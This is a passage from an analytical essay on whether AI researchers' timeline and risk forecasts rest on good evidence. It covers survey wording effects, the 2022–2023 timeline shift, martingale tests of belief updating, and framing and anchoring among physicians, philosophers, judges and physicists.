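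People can disagree widely even when wording doesn't affect their answers. If one expert says 0.01% and another says 50%, however the question is worded, at least one of them must be badly wrong. But each could have a definite opinion based on evidence that the other lacks or interprets differently.

In ESPAI, respondents' disagreement was much larger than the average effect of wording. Among people who received the same direct question, the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically are from the mean, was between 22 and 26 percentage points. The means for the three versions differed by at most five points, and the choice of version accounted for only about 0.6% of the variance in the answers. These figures don't limit how much the wording affected individuals, because increases in some people's answers could have mostly cancelled out decreases in others'. They also don't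 measure the effect of asking for percentages in the first place.

The XPT answers are even more spread out, partly because participants could give very small probabilities. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was around 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but two gave far lower ones. The experts' answers for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude.

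Disagreement between the groups also depends on the deadline:

| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Both groups gave much higher probabilities for later dates, so they were paying attention to the deadline and not just writing down a habitual number.

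Some of the apparent disagreement may come from how people choose numbers. Two forecasters who both think extinction by 2030 is practically impossible might write 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, because neither has experience distinguishing such small probabilities. Their answers would differ by a factor of 10,000 even though they hold the same opinion. This is less likely to explain the differences among the AI experts' answers for 2100, since someone who says 1 in 1,000 and someone who says 90% clearly expect different outcomes.

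XPT participants had incentives to persuade one another, yet Morris reports that after months of argument they disagreed about extinction caused by AI nearly as much as they had at the beginning. Their opinions seem to have been resilient, which one would not expect if they had made up their answers on the spot. But opinions can also be resilient because people ignore evidence. Experts and superforecasters agreed on many questions about the next few years, which suggests that their dispute had little to do with the evidence they expected to see soon. The large difference in their estimates for 2100 must therefore come mostly from assumptions that those near-term questions did not test.

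## The shift in timelines from 2022 to 2023 and since

The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI, then to 2047 fourteen months later. The date for FAOL rose by 28 years to 2164 between 2016 and 2022, then fell by 48 years to 2116 over the same fourteen months. These shifts are the main support for the argument's second premise, that researchers' answers change over time more than the evidence does.

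### What moved and what stayed

Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the shift. Grace and colleagues compared people who named years in the two rounds, using Yuen's test, which drops the most extreme answers at both ends before comparing averages, so a few answers of "never" can't determine the result. In 2023 these respondents put HLMI 12.5 fewer years away than their counterparts had in 2022 (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). For FAOL the difference was 37.5 years (13 to 62). If opinion hadn't changed, gaps this large would appear about once in 10,000 surveys for HLMI and once in 200 for FAOL. The test leaves out people who gave probabilities, a format that produces later dates, but even their 2023 date for HLMI was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

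Changes in method don't explain the shift either. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but authors from the original two conferences and other authors gave 50% dates that differed by only about three months for HLMI and six years for FAOL. The analysts also began recording "never" as 100 million years instead of the largest number of years anyone else had given, which would make the 2023 dates later if it had any effect.

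The early part of the HLMI curve moved much less than the middle. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while the date for a 10% chance moved two years later.

Forecasts for narrow tasks also moved little. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, and their 50% dates moved 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Grace and colleagues could compare 18 tasks with the first round in 2016, and the dates for 15 of them had moved later since then. The dates for the jobs of truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson had also moved later, while the date for AI researcher had moved earlier.

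It seems strange that the forecast date for HLMI moved earlier while the dates for some narrow tasks leading to it moved later. Part of the explanation is that time had passed. Ana, the imaginary respondent who thought HLMI was 20 years away, would still think so after a year with no HLMI and no other relevant news, because of the shape of her curve, so her date would move a year later every year. Forecasts for narrow tasks can move later in the same way, so a later date doesn't have to mean that researchers thought progress had slowed. But this explanation only works for tasks that AI still couldn't do, and AI Impacts kept tasks on the list whether or not its staff thought AI had already achieved them.

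### One change of pace, several changes of date

The remaining time until HLMI and FAOL fell by similar proportions, although the forecast dates shifted by 13 and 48 years. HLMI went from 38 years away to 24, a drop of 37%, and FAOL went from 142 years away to 93, a drop of 35%.

A simple model shows how one change of mind could produce both. Suppose a researcher thinks of a milestone as a distance that the field covers at a steady pace:

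years remaining = distance / pace

If the researcher decides that the field is moving 1.55 times as fast as it seemed to be a year earlier, the dates change like this:

| Years away in 2022 | Years away in 2023 | Change in the date | Change in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.9 | 1.1 years earlier | 1.0 for the average task |
| 10 | 6.5 | 2.5 years earlier | |
| 38 | 24.5 | 12.5 years earlier | 13 for HLMI |
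| 142 | 91.6 | 49.4 years earlier | 48 for FAOL |

(The change in the date is one year less than the fall in years remaining, because a year has passed.)

In 2023 researchers put all but six of the 39 tasks within ten years, so a typical task could plausibly be six years away. The small shift for tasks is therefore consistent with the large shifts for HLMI and FAOL. The shifts would also be consistent if researchers had decided that less progress was needed and had not changed their estimate of its pace.

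A much smaller change of mind can still move a distant date a long way. Someone who raised their estimate of the pace of progress by only 10% would forecast FAOL 13 years earlier, but a task six years away about six months earlier. Counting years therefore exaggerates how much people have changed their minds about distant events.

It is less clear that researchers perceived a faster pace. AI Impacts asked them whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. The share choosing the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, so it rose only slightly between the last two rounds. The question doesn't measure how much faster progress had become, though, and the median respondent had worked in the area for only five years. A computer vision researcher might also have seen no acceleration in that area and still have been impressed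 by progress in language processing.

### Learning or mood

The change in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys may reflect what researchers learned from new AI systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Both could write essays, answer questions and produce working code on request. Anyone who had thought such systems were a decade away had good reason to revise their other forecasts.

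The milestones that moved most also fit this explanation quite well. These are some of the results of Yuen's test on individual milestones, again for people who named years:

| Milestone | Fewer years away in 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher's job | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Good answers to unsettled factual questions | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
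| Retail salesperson's job | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Folding laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Truck driver's job | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Assembling any LEGO set | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 |

(About 1.2 years of any fall would come from the passage of time alone.)

The large changes were mostly in forecasts for writing, answering questions, and jobs that depend on them. A general mood of excitement about AI should have brought truck driving and laundry closer too. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait for AI to write bestselling fiction fell by more than half, putting it at about 2030, which suggests that language models had surprised many respondents. Seven of the 32 tasks had become significantly closer, where chance would produce one or two. One of the seven, a robot beating the fastest human runners in a street race, doesn't fit the pattern.

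Publicity could have produced a similar pattern, because it focused on the same products. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, many well-known researchers signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulating it. A respondent who had read little about GPT-4's abilities but a lot about its importance might also have predicted earlier dates for writing and research.

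There are other reasons to suspect volatility. The six years before the 2022 round included the development of modern language models, yet the HLMI date moved by one year. The next fourteen months moved it by 13. If both changes were the right size, those fourteen months must have brought far more net evidence for early HLMI than the previous six years. It is more likely that researchers reacted too little before 2022, too much afterwards, or both. (Some of the earlier evidence may have gone unnoticed in the headline date because it offset six years of waiting.)

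Researchers may also have little to constrain their forecasts of distant dates. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between when a researcher expected human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and when the same researcher expected nearer milestones. If someone's HLMI date doesn't depend on what they expect in the next decade, a change of mood could easily shift it. But each respondent dated only three of the nearer milestones, so a modest correlation would have been hard to detect.

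### Forty-nine people who answered twice

None of these comparisons shows an individual researcher changing their mind, because each ESPAI round drew a new sample. In a rare exception, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to an earlier forecast of HLMI in the same question format.

The group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. This change wasn't statistically significant, so it may be just noise in a small group. If it was real, the passage of about three years could explain only a small part of the 14-year shift.

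Separate samples, by contrast, gave similar dates. The 50% date was 2058 for the 2016 respondents, by the method Zhang and colleagues used, and 2060 for the researchers they first contacted in 2019. Zhang and colleagues describe this as stability. However, the 2019 sample was asked about an easier milestone than HLMI. An easier milestone should have an earlier date, so the similar dates could hide a shift towards later forecasts.

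Meanwhile, forecast dates for 13 of 18 nearer milestones had moved earlier, even though the 2019 question was harder to satisfy. It asked when someone would achieve the milestone and make it public, while the 2016 question asked only when it would be feasible. So researchers seem to have expected faster progress in the near term without expecting HLMI any sooner. This difference is hard to explain by a general change of mood, but it also suggests that evidence about the near term had little influence on the HLMI forecast.

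Even in the recontacted group, members could have changed their forecasts by large amounts in opposite directions without the group's date showing it. Zhang and colleagues recommend following larger groups for longer to show how individuals respond to progress.

### How much should a forecast move?

Deciding whether a shift was too large requires some idea of how much a reasonable person's forecast should move. Probability theory provides one rule. Let p₀ be someone's probability today that HLMI will arrive by 2047, and p₁ the probability they will give next year. Then

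p₀ = E[p₁]

where E means the average over everything they think they might learn, weighted by how likely they think it is. A person who is certain of saying 60% next year already has reason to say 60% now. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

The rule allows people to expect their forecast to move in one direction, as long as a less likely but larger move in the other direction balances it. Someone whose forecast is 20% might see an 80% chance of it falling to 15% and a 20% chance of it rising to 40%, which still averages 20%.

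It also applies to the probability that HLMI arrives by a fixed year, but not exactly to the 50% date. Ana can be about 97% sure that her 50% date will move a year later over the next year, because she gives HLMI only a 3% chance of arriving in that time. Repeated changes in the same direction therefore don't prove that forecasters are making a mistake, although a long run of large ones would be suspicious.

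In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derive a test for excessive movement from the same rule. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster,

E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)]

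The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. They are equal because each simplifies to E[p₁²] − p₀² when E[p₁] = p₀. Evidence that moves a person's opinion should, on average, also make them more certain.

Suppose a researcher's probability goes from 30% to 50%, back to 30%, and then to 50% again. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, so each change adds 0.04 and the total is 0.12, but uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), has risen from 0.21 to 0.25. If the researcher's opinions on many questions kept moving like this without settling, that would be good evidence of volatility.

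One jump is much harder to interpret. The 2022 curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, so its value for 2047 was probably around 40%. In 2023 it was 50%. The famous 13-year shift was therefore a change of roughly ten percentage points in the chance of HLMI by 2047. Imagine a rational forecaster at 40% who expects the coming year's news to move the probability to either 50% or 30%, with equal chances:

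| Outcome | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 50% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Falls to 30% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The averages match, as they should. But an observer who sees only the rise might wrongly accuse the forecaster of overreacting, because the forecaster's opinion changed while uncertainty grew.

The large number of respondents doesn't solve this problem, because all 2,778 people in the 2023 round had lived through the same fourteen months. Their reactions to ChatGPT are closer to one test than to thousands. Applying Augenblick and Rabin's method properly would require asking the same researchers for probabilities of many different events, repeatedly, over several years. ESPAI has recorded one large shift in HLMI forecasts, between two different samples, so its data can't show whether the shift was excessive or reasonable.

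### Changes that people could have seen coming

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the rule to people's worries about AI. He argues that many people accept in the abstract that AI will become very powerful, but worry much more once they see it happening. If they can predict this reaction, they should worry more now.

The rule limits how much change a person can consistently expect. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will one day put it at 50%, because a 10% chance of reaching 50% already accounts for the whole 5%. If they think more advanced AI is quite likely to frighten them into saying 50%, they should raise their estimate now.

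Similarly, a researcher who fully expected something like ChatGPT by 2023, and still put HLMI at 2060, learned nothing new from its release and had no reason to change that date. A researcher who changed it anyway may have been correcting an earlier failure to think through what such a system would imply. That is plausible for ESPAI respondents, most of whom had not given much thought to the timing of HLMI.

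An opinion can change by more than the latest evidence warrants because the person has finally taken account of older evidence they should have considered sooner. The change then looks like overreaction, but the new opinion rests on more evidence than the old one did. This possibility complicates the argument that unstable forecasts lack an evidential basis.

### What the same people have said since

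LEAP provides the best recent evidence about individuals. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey, held about nine months earlier. To forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, members assigned probabilities to the ten levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The institute then calculated an average level for each person.

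Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Another 15% raised their answer by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because a point is a large distance on this scale, roughly the difference between credit cards and electricity. Some people would also stay within a point by chance. If members' averages followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and everyone drew their second answer at random from the same curve, about 52% would land within a point of their first answer. If the standard deviation were only 0.63, 74% would. The institute could settle how stable the answers are by publishing the correlation between each person's two answers,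 as political scientists do.

The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose answers moved only from 7.18 to 7.25. If media excitement had caused the experts' shift, we might expect it to have affected the public at least as much. The experts and superforecasters may instead have been responding to technical progress that most people don't follow.

LEAP can't yet show whether its members have changed their timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does agree, the median expert expected this to happen by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters'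 median was 2047.

The 2050 date excludes the 20% chance of no agreement this century. Including that chance gives roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the overall 50% date would be about 2057. The institute reported no earlier answers to compare with these. The survey also closed months before the events that led several prominent forecasters to change their minds later in 2026.

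Grace and colleagues report that users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median date for the first general AI system of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Users can revise their forecasts at any time, and people also join and leave, so the eight-year shift combines changes of mind with changes in who was forecasting.

### Forecasters who gave their reasons

Some forecasters have publicly explained why they changed their forecasts, so readers can compare each change with the evidence for it. These forecasters are few and follow AI timelines far more closely than most ESPAI respondents do, so their behaviour doesn't show how typical researchers behave.

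In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Evidence from the next several months made the fastest scenarios look less likely. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having thought that by August AI might be able to complete software tasks that take people eight hours, with a 50% success rate. Progress was faster than in earlier years, but there was no jump large enough to reach that level.

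Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. By January 2026 his median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

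One reason they gave was that the length of software tasks AI can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR measures by how long the tasks would take a person, was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo's estimate of its doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task that an automated coder would have to manage from three years to one, because of how impressive the model Claude Opus 4.6 was. At one doubling every four months, that reduction alone brings the date about six months closer. The doubling time comes largely from data that other people can check, but the reduction from three years to one is a personal judgement that short-lived enthusiasm for a new model could easily influence.

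*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before, although the team had added new methods and felt more confident. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By the update's calculation, AI's contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the team's forecasting model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an increase that large by November.

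Before the METR report, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. Afterwards, all of the update's authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

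Evidence that a forecaster considered very unlikely should usually change their opinion a lot, but the right amount depends heavily on how much they trust the evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a "fast" world, where a report like METR's has a 50% chance of appearing, and a 90% chance to a "slow" world, where it has a 3% chance. After seeing the report, they should raise the probability of the fast world to about 65%. But if imperfect methods would produce such a report 15% of the time in the slow world, they should raise it only to 27%.

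In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people put too much trust in conclusions drawn from METR's findings. Tadepalli had largely endorsed those findings in an earlier explainer, but became less comfortable with them after more thought. Anthropic might have progressed faster partly because it ran more experiments on more computers. Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls in which Anthropic's researchers reported that AI had made their work up to 12 times as fast. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. Answers from OpenAI's researchers about what they would give up to keep their AI tools imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

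Tadepalli suspects that the format of the polls made the answers larger, since people willing to say "12 times as productive" might not say "1,100% more productive". If so, a framing effect in a survey of AI researchers contributed to some of the largest recent changes in timelines. Tadepalli also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". A forecaster who responds strongly to signs of rapid progress and weakly to signs of slower progress will change their forecasts in a predictable direction, which violates the martingale rule.

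The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind for partly different reasons. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that within a few months he went from expecting superintelligence in "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030. He cites the METR report, debates with other people, and AI's rapid progress in fields where computers can check the answers.

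Zvi Mowshowitz, called thezvi in earlier sections, thinks many of these people were catching up. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says many updates "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously", because AI companies had already been describing similar acceleration. Carlsmith warned about this kind of mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, supports the idea that most forecasters had been too slow. But Mowshowitz worries that some people have gone too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

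Forecasters who reason carefully can reach different conclusions from largely the same evidence. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate in which the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Neither thought the difference in their probabilities was huge, although it sounds much larger when expressed in dates.

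### Changes of mind and changes of group

Only some of these comparisons follow the same people:

| Period | Forecast | Same people? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | HLMI, recontacted researchers | Yes, 49 | 2062 | 2076 |
| 2016–2022 | HLMI, ESPAI | No | 2061 | 2060 |
| 2022–2023 | HLMI, ESPAI | No | 2060 | 2047 |
| 2023–2025 | General AI, Metaculus | Partly | 2039 | 2031 |
| 2025–2026 | AI's impact by 2040, LEAP experts | Yes | Level 7.86 | Level 8.06 |
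| January–April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Yes | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| January–April 2026 | Automated coder, Lifland | Yes | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

Comparing forecasts from different rows can create an apparent trend that no single group's forecasts followed. Much of the 29-year gap between ESPAI's 2022 forecast of 2060 and Metaculus's 2025 forecast of 2031 comes from comparing different people and different milestones, so it doesn't show that expert timelines shortened by 29 years in three years.

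ESPAI's respondents gave 2047 in 2023 and LEAP's experts gave 2050 in 2026, but this difference does not show that experts became more sceptical, because the two dates answer different questions. LEAP's date is for when a panel would agree that AI had reached a milestone that excludes physical work, and it assumes that the panel agrees before 2100. The LEAP members who answered the same question twice moved, on average, towards expecting more from AI. AI Impacts would have to ask the researchers who answered ESPAI in 2023 again to find out whether their views have moved too.

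## Whether well-informed experts in other fields show the same instability

The argument's third premise is that well-grounded opinion wouldn't change with the wording of a question or move more than the evidence does. One way to test this premise is to look at experts who plainly have good evidence. If their answers are also unstable, instability alone can't show that AI researchers lack good evidence.

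### The same facts in different words

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) gave 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic illnesses the results of surgery and radiation for lung cancer. They asked everyone to imagine having the disease and choose between the two treatments. Some people saw the results as chances of living and others as chances of dying. The two versions are equivalent, because a 90% chance of living through an operation is a 10% chance of dying from it. All three groups, including the physicians, found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures were chances of living.

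Respondents also chose surgery more often when the data named the treatments, and when the data gave life expectancy instead of the chance of surviving for various periods. Those effects aren't purely due to framing, because both changes altered the information available. A physician who knows which treatment is surgery can draw on other knowledge about it, and life expectancy doesn't show when the deaths occur. Only the switch between the chance of living and the chance of dying kept the information the same. The researchers supplied that information, so a lack of it can't explain the effect of the switch.

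Philosophers' answers also shift with a question's wording, although they practise spotting distinctions that don't matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths and 32% when it mentioned people saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%.

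Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long as the others, but the framing effect was no smaller among them.

They also varied the order of two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar at the cost of one life. In one version a switch diverts the boxcar towards the victim, and in the other the victim is pushed or dropped into its path. Among 99 professors specialising in ethics, 26% judged the two acts equally good or bad when they saw the switch version first, and 56% when they saw it second. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the problem were no less affected by the order than the rest. A guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral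 Judgments*, reports that later work has confirmed such findings. Likewise, if AI researchers said their timelines were settled, that wouldn't be good evidence that a question's wording had no influence on them.

The different answers to the disease problem may have been reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the safe programme really is better when described by the number saved than by the number who die. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should have had the same effect in the second scenario each person read, but answers there were closer to an even split. The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations may also have arisen because respondents took the two questions to mean different things.

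### Judges and random numbers

Sentencing is closer to forecasting because the answer is a number. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, describes an experiment with practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. They read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, which the instructions described as random. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences.

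In another experiment, junior lawyers set the demand themselves by throwing dice that the researchers had loaded to give the same two numbers. The higher demand again led to longer sentences, although 79% of the lawyers said it was irrelevant to their decision. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack first reported both experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006).

These experiments were small, with 39 and 52 participants. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*. In studies that compared a high number with a low one, the average decisions differed by 0.91 standard deviations. This fell to 0.62 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished because they found little effect. Legal professionals were slightly less susceptible than other people, but the difference could be due to chance.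 Results varied widely between experiments. In a series with international arbitrators, the difference was 1.75 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.03 in another.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the dice experiment, and its design may have made the effect larger. Participants had to say whether the random demand was too high or too low before they chose a sentence. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point to evidence that anchoring can disappear without that step. They left it out of their own experiment with 475 German law students, and the demands of both prosecution and defence still influenced sentences. But those demands came from lawyers arguing the case, so the students may reasonably have taken them into account.

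*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) provides better evidence on judges. In its experiment, 299 judges from seven countries spent up to 55 minutes on a realistic appeal. Software randomly assigned each judge a precedent and a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor. The precedent should have mattered, but its effect was barely detectable. Spamann estimates that this effect was smaller than the effects of the anchors and of irrelevant facts about the defendant.

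These judges' evidential basis was partly weak, at least in the sense that they didn't fully use the evidence in front of them, but their sentences still depended mostly on the facts of the case. In the research that Englich reviews, experienced judges gave between nothing and 15 months for the shoplifting, and between nothing and five and a half years for a rape. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report an experiment in which judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience considered an irrelevant demand of 12 or 34 months from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. The higher demand made their sentences almost eight months longer. That is a serious injustice to a defendant, but the difference would have been 22 months if the judges had simply repeated the last number they had heard.

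Knowledge does seem to reduce anchoring, the influence of arbitrary numbers on people's estimates. *What have I just done?*, a paper on how people judge their own recent behaviour, describes a study of Germans estimating prices around the time the euro replaced the mark. Before the change, arbitrary numbers affected their estimates more in euros than in marks. Several months afterwards, when people had got used to the euro, the pattern reversed. The same people, or people much like them, were therefore more susceptible when they knew the unit less well. Researchers who use anchoring to find out what people know should measure how strong it is, because its presence alone is weak evidence.

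### Measurements that move by more than their errors

Scientists also revise their answers by more than their stated uncertainty allows. Henrion and Fischhoff showed in 1986 that newer, more precise measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, often fell outside the error bars of older ones. A draft report from the US Climate Change Science Program, CCSP (2008), uses their work to show that overconfidence extends to technical judgments. In ordinary experiments, ranges meant to have a 98% chance of containing a quantity missed it 5% to 50% of the time.

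Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, made a much larger comparison, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined stated error:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results and u₁ and u₂ are their standard errors. If scientists estimated their errors correctly and the errors were normally distributed, z would exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and almost never exceed 5.

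| Measurements | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 5% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Many of the large disagreements come from causes that nobody had thought of. For five years, physicists at the LEP particle collider didn't know that current leaking from a nearby electric railway was disturbing the collider's magnetic field and affecting their measurements of the Z boson's mass. The physicists clearly had evidence about the mass, even though their measurements were affected by something as irrelevant to it as a survey's wording is to when HLMI will arrive.

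The last row of the table also suggests caution in interpreting stable answers. In the comparisons between laboratories, nobody knew the expected value or the others' results. Particle and nuclear physicists usually have an expected value in mind, and Bailey notes that this may influence results from supposedly independent experiments. The laboratories disagree more, but they work in different fields, such as toxicology and food testing, so not knowing these values may not be the reason. Still, experts can agree with one another, or with their own past answers, partly because they know what answer to expect.

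According to Physics Today's *Adjusting the values of the fundamental constants*, scientists calculate the recommended values of physical constants together, so a change in a single item of data will generally change many of them. Similarly, one new belief about the pace of AI progress could have moved the forecast dates for both HLMI and FAOL.

The two kinds of revision differ greatly in size, though. Suppose a physicist reports 100.00 with an error of 0.01, and a better experiment gives 100.05. The result has moved by five times its stated error, but by only 0.05% of its value. Between 2022 and 2023 the expected wait for HLMI fell by 37%. The AI researchers had admitted to a great deal of uncertainty, whereas the physicist had excellent evidence and overstated its precision. Physics therefore shows that fields with good evidence often make revisions larger than the stated error, but not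 that they often revise a central estimate by a third in 14 months.

### How closely the cases match

None of these experts was doing quite what ESPAI asks of AI researchers:

| Experts | What they gave | Is there a correct answer? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | A choice of treatment | It depends on the patient's values | The description |
| Philosophers | A choice or moral rating | Disputed | The description or the order |
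| Judges | A sentence in months | Only within broad limits | An irrelevant number |
| Scientists | A measured quantity | Yes | The laboratory, method or date |
| AI researchers | A forecast | Yes, but nobody knows it yet | The wording or the date |

The studies of physicians and philosophers show most clearly that wording affects experts, but they are the least comparable to surveys of AI researchers' forecasts. Someone can know every fact about two cancer treatments and still be torn between avoiding an early death and having a better chance of a long life. The wording may change which treatment they choose without changing what they believe. A researcher estimating when HLMI will arrive doesn't have to choose between competing values.

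Judges are a better match because they have to turn a general impression, such as "fairly serious", into a number on a long scale. Researchers asked for a year do something similar with an impression such as "not soon". Scientific measurements are most like the forecasts themselves, since both concern quantities with a correct value. But scientists can repeat an experiment and find their mistakes, as the physicists at LEP eventually did, whereas nobody can measure the date of HLMI in advance.

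Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which intelligence analysts, who are professional forecasters, were more prone than college students to the framing effect in the disease problem. But the analysts were choosing between programmes rather than predicting anything.

### What an unstable answer is worth as evidence

These comparisons bear on the argument through a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a finding favours one explanation over another. Let I be some instability in the answers. The ratio is

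L = P(I, if the basis is weak) / P(I, if the basis is strong)

Learning about I multiplies the odds that the basis is weak by the ratio L. If L is 1, the odds stay the same, however striking the finding is.

The mere presence of a framing effect does little to show whether the researchers' evidential basis is weak or strong, as invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a survey of this size would detect some framing effect 98% of the time if the basis were weak and 90% of the time if it were strong. The ratio is about 1.1, which would raise someone's confidence that the basis is weak from 50% to 52%. The 90% figure has to be high because physicians, philosophers and judges all show such effects. It may be somewhat too high, since studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, but lowering it to 70% would raise the ratio only to 1.4.

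Suppose a 70-year gap between two wordings, about the size of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, would appear 15% of the time if the forecasts had a weak basis and 1% of the time if they had a strong one. The ratio is then 15, and the same person would become 94% confident that the basis is weak. The size of an effect matters more than its presence because almost any group of experts will show some effect, but only some groups will show a very large one.

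That calculation assumes that both wordings ask about the same event. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that respondents took the two questions to be about different events, and that a gap of 70 years would certainly follow if they did. Then

L = (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15) / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 2.2

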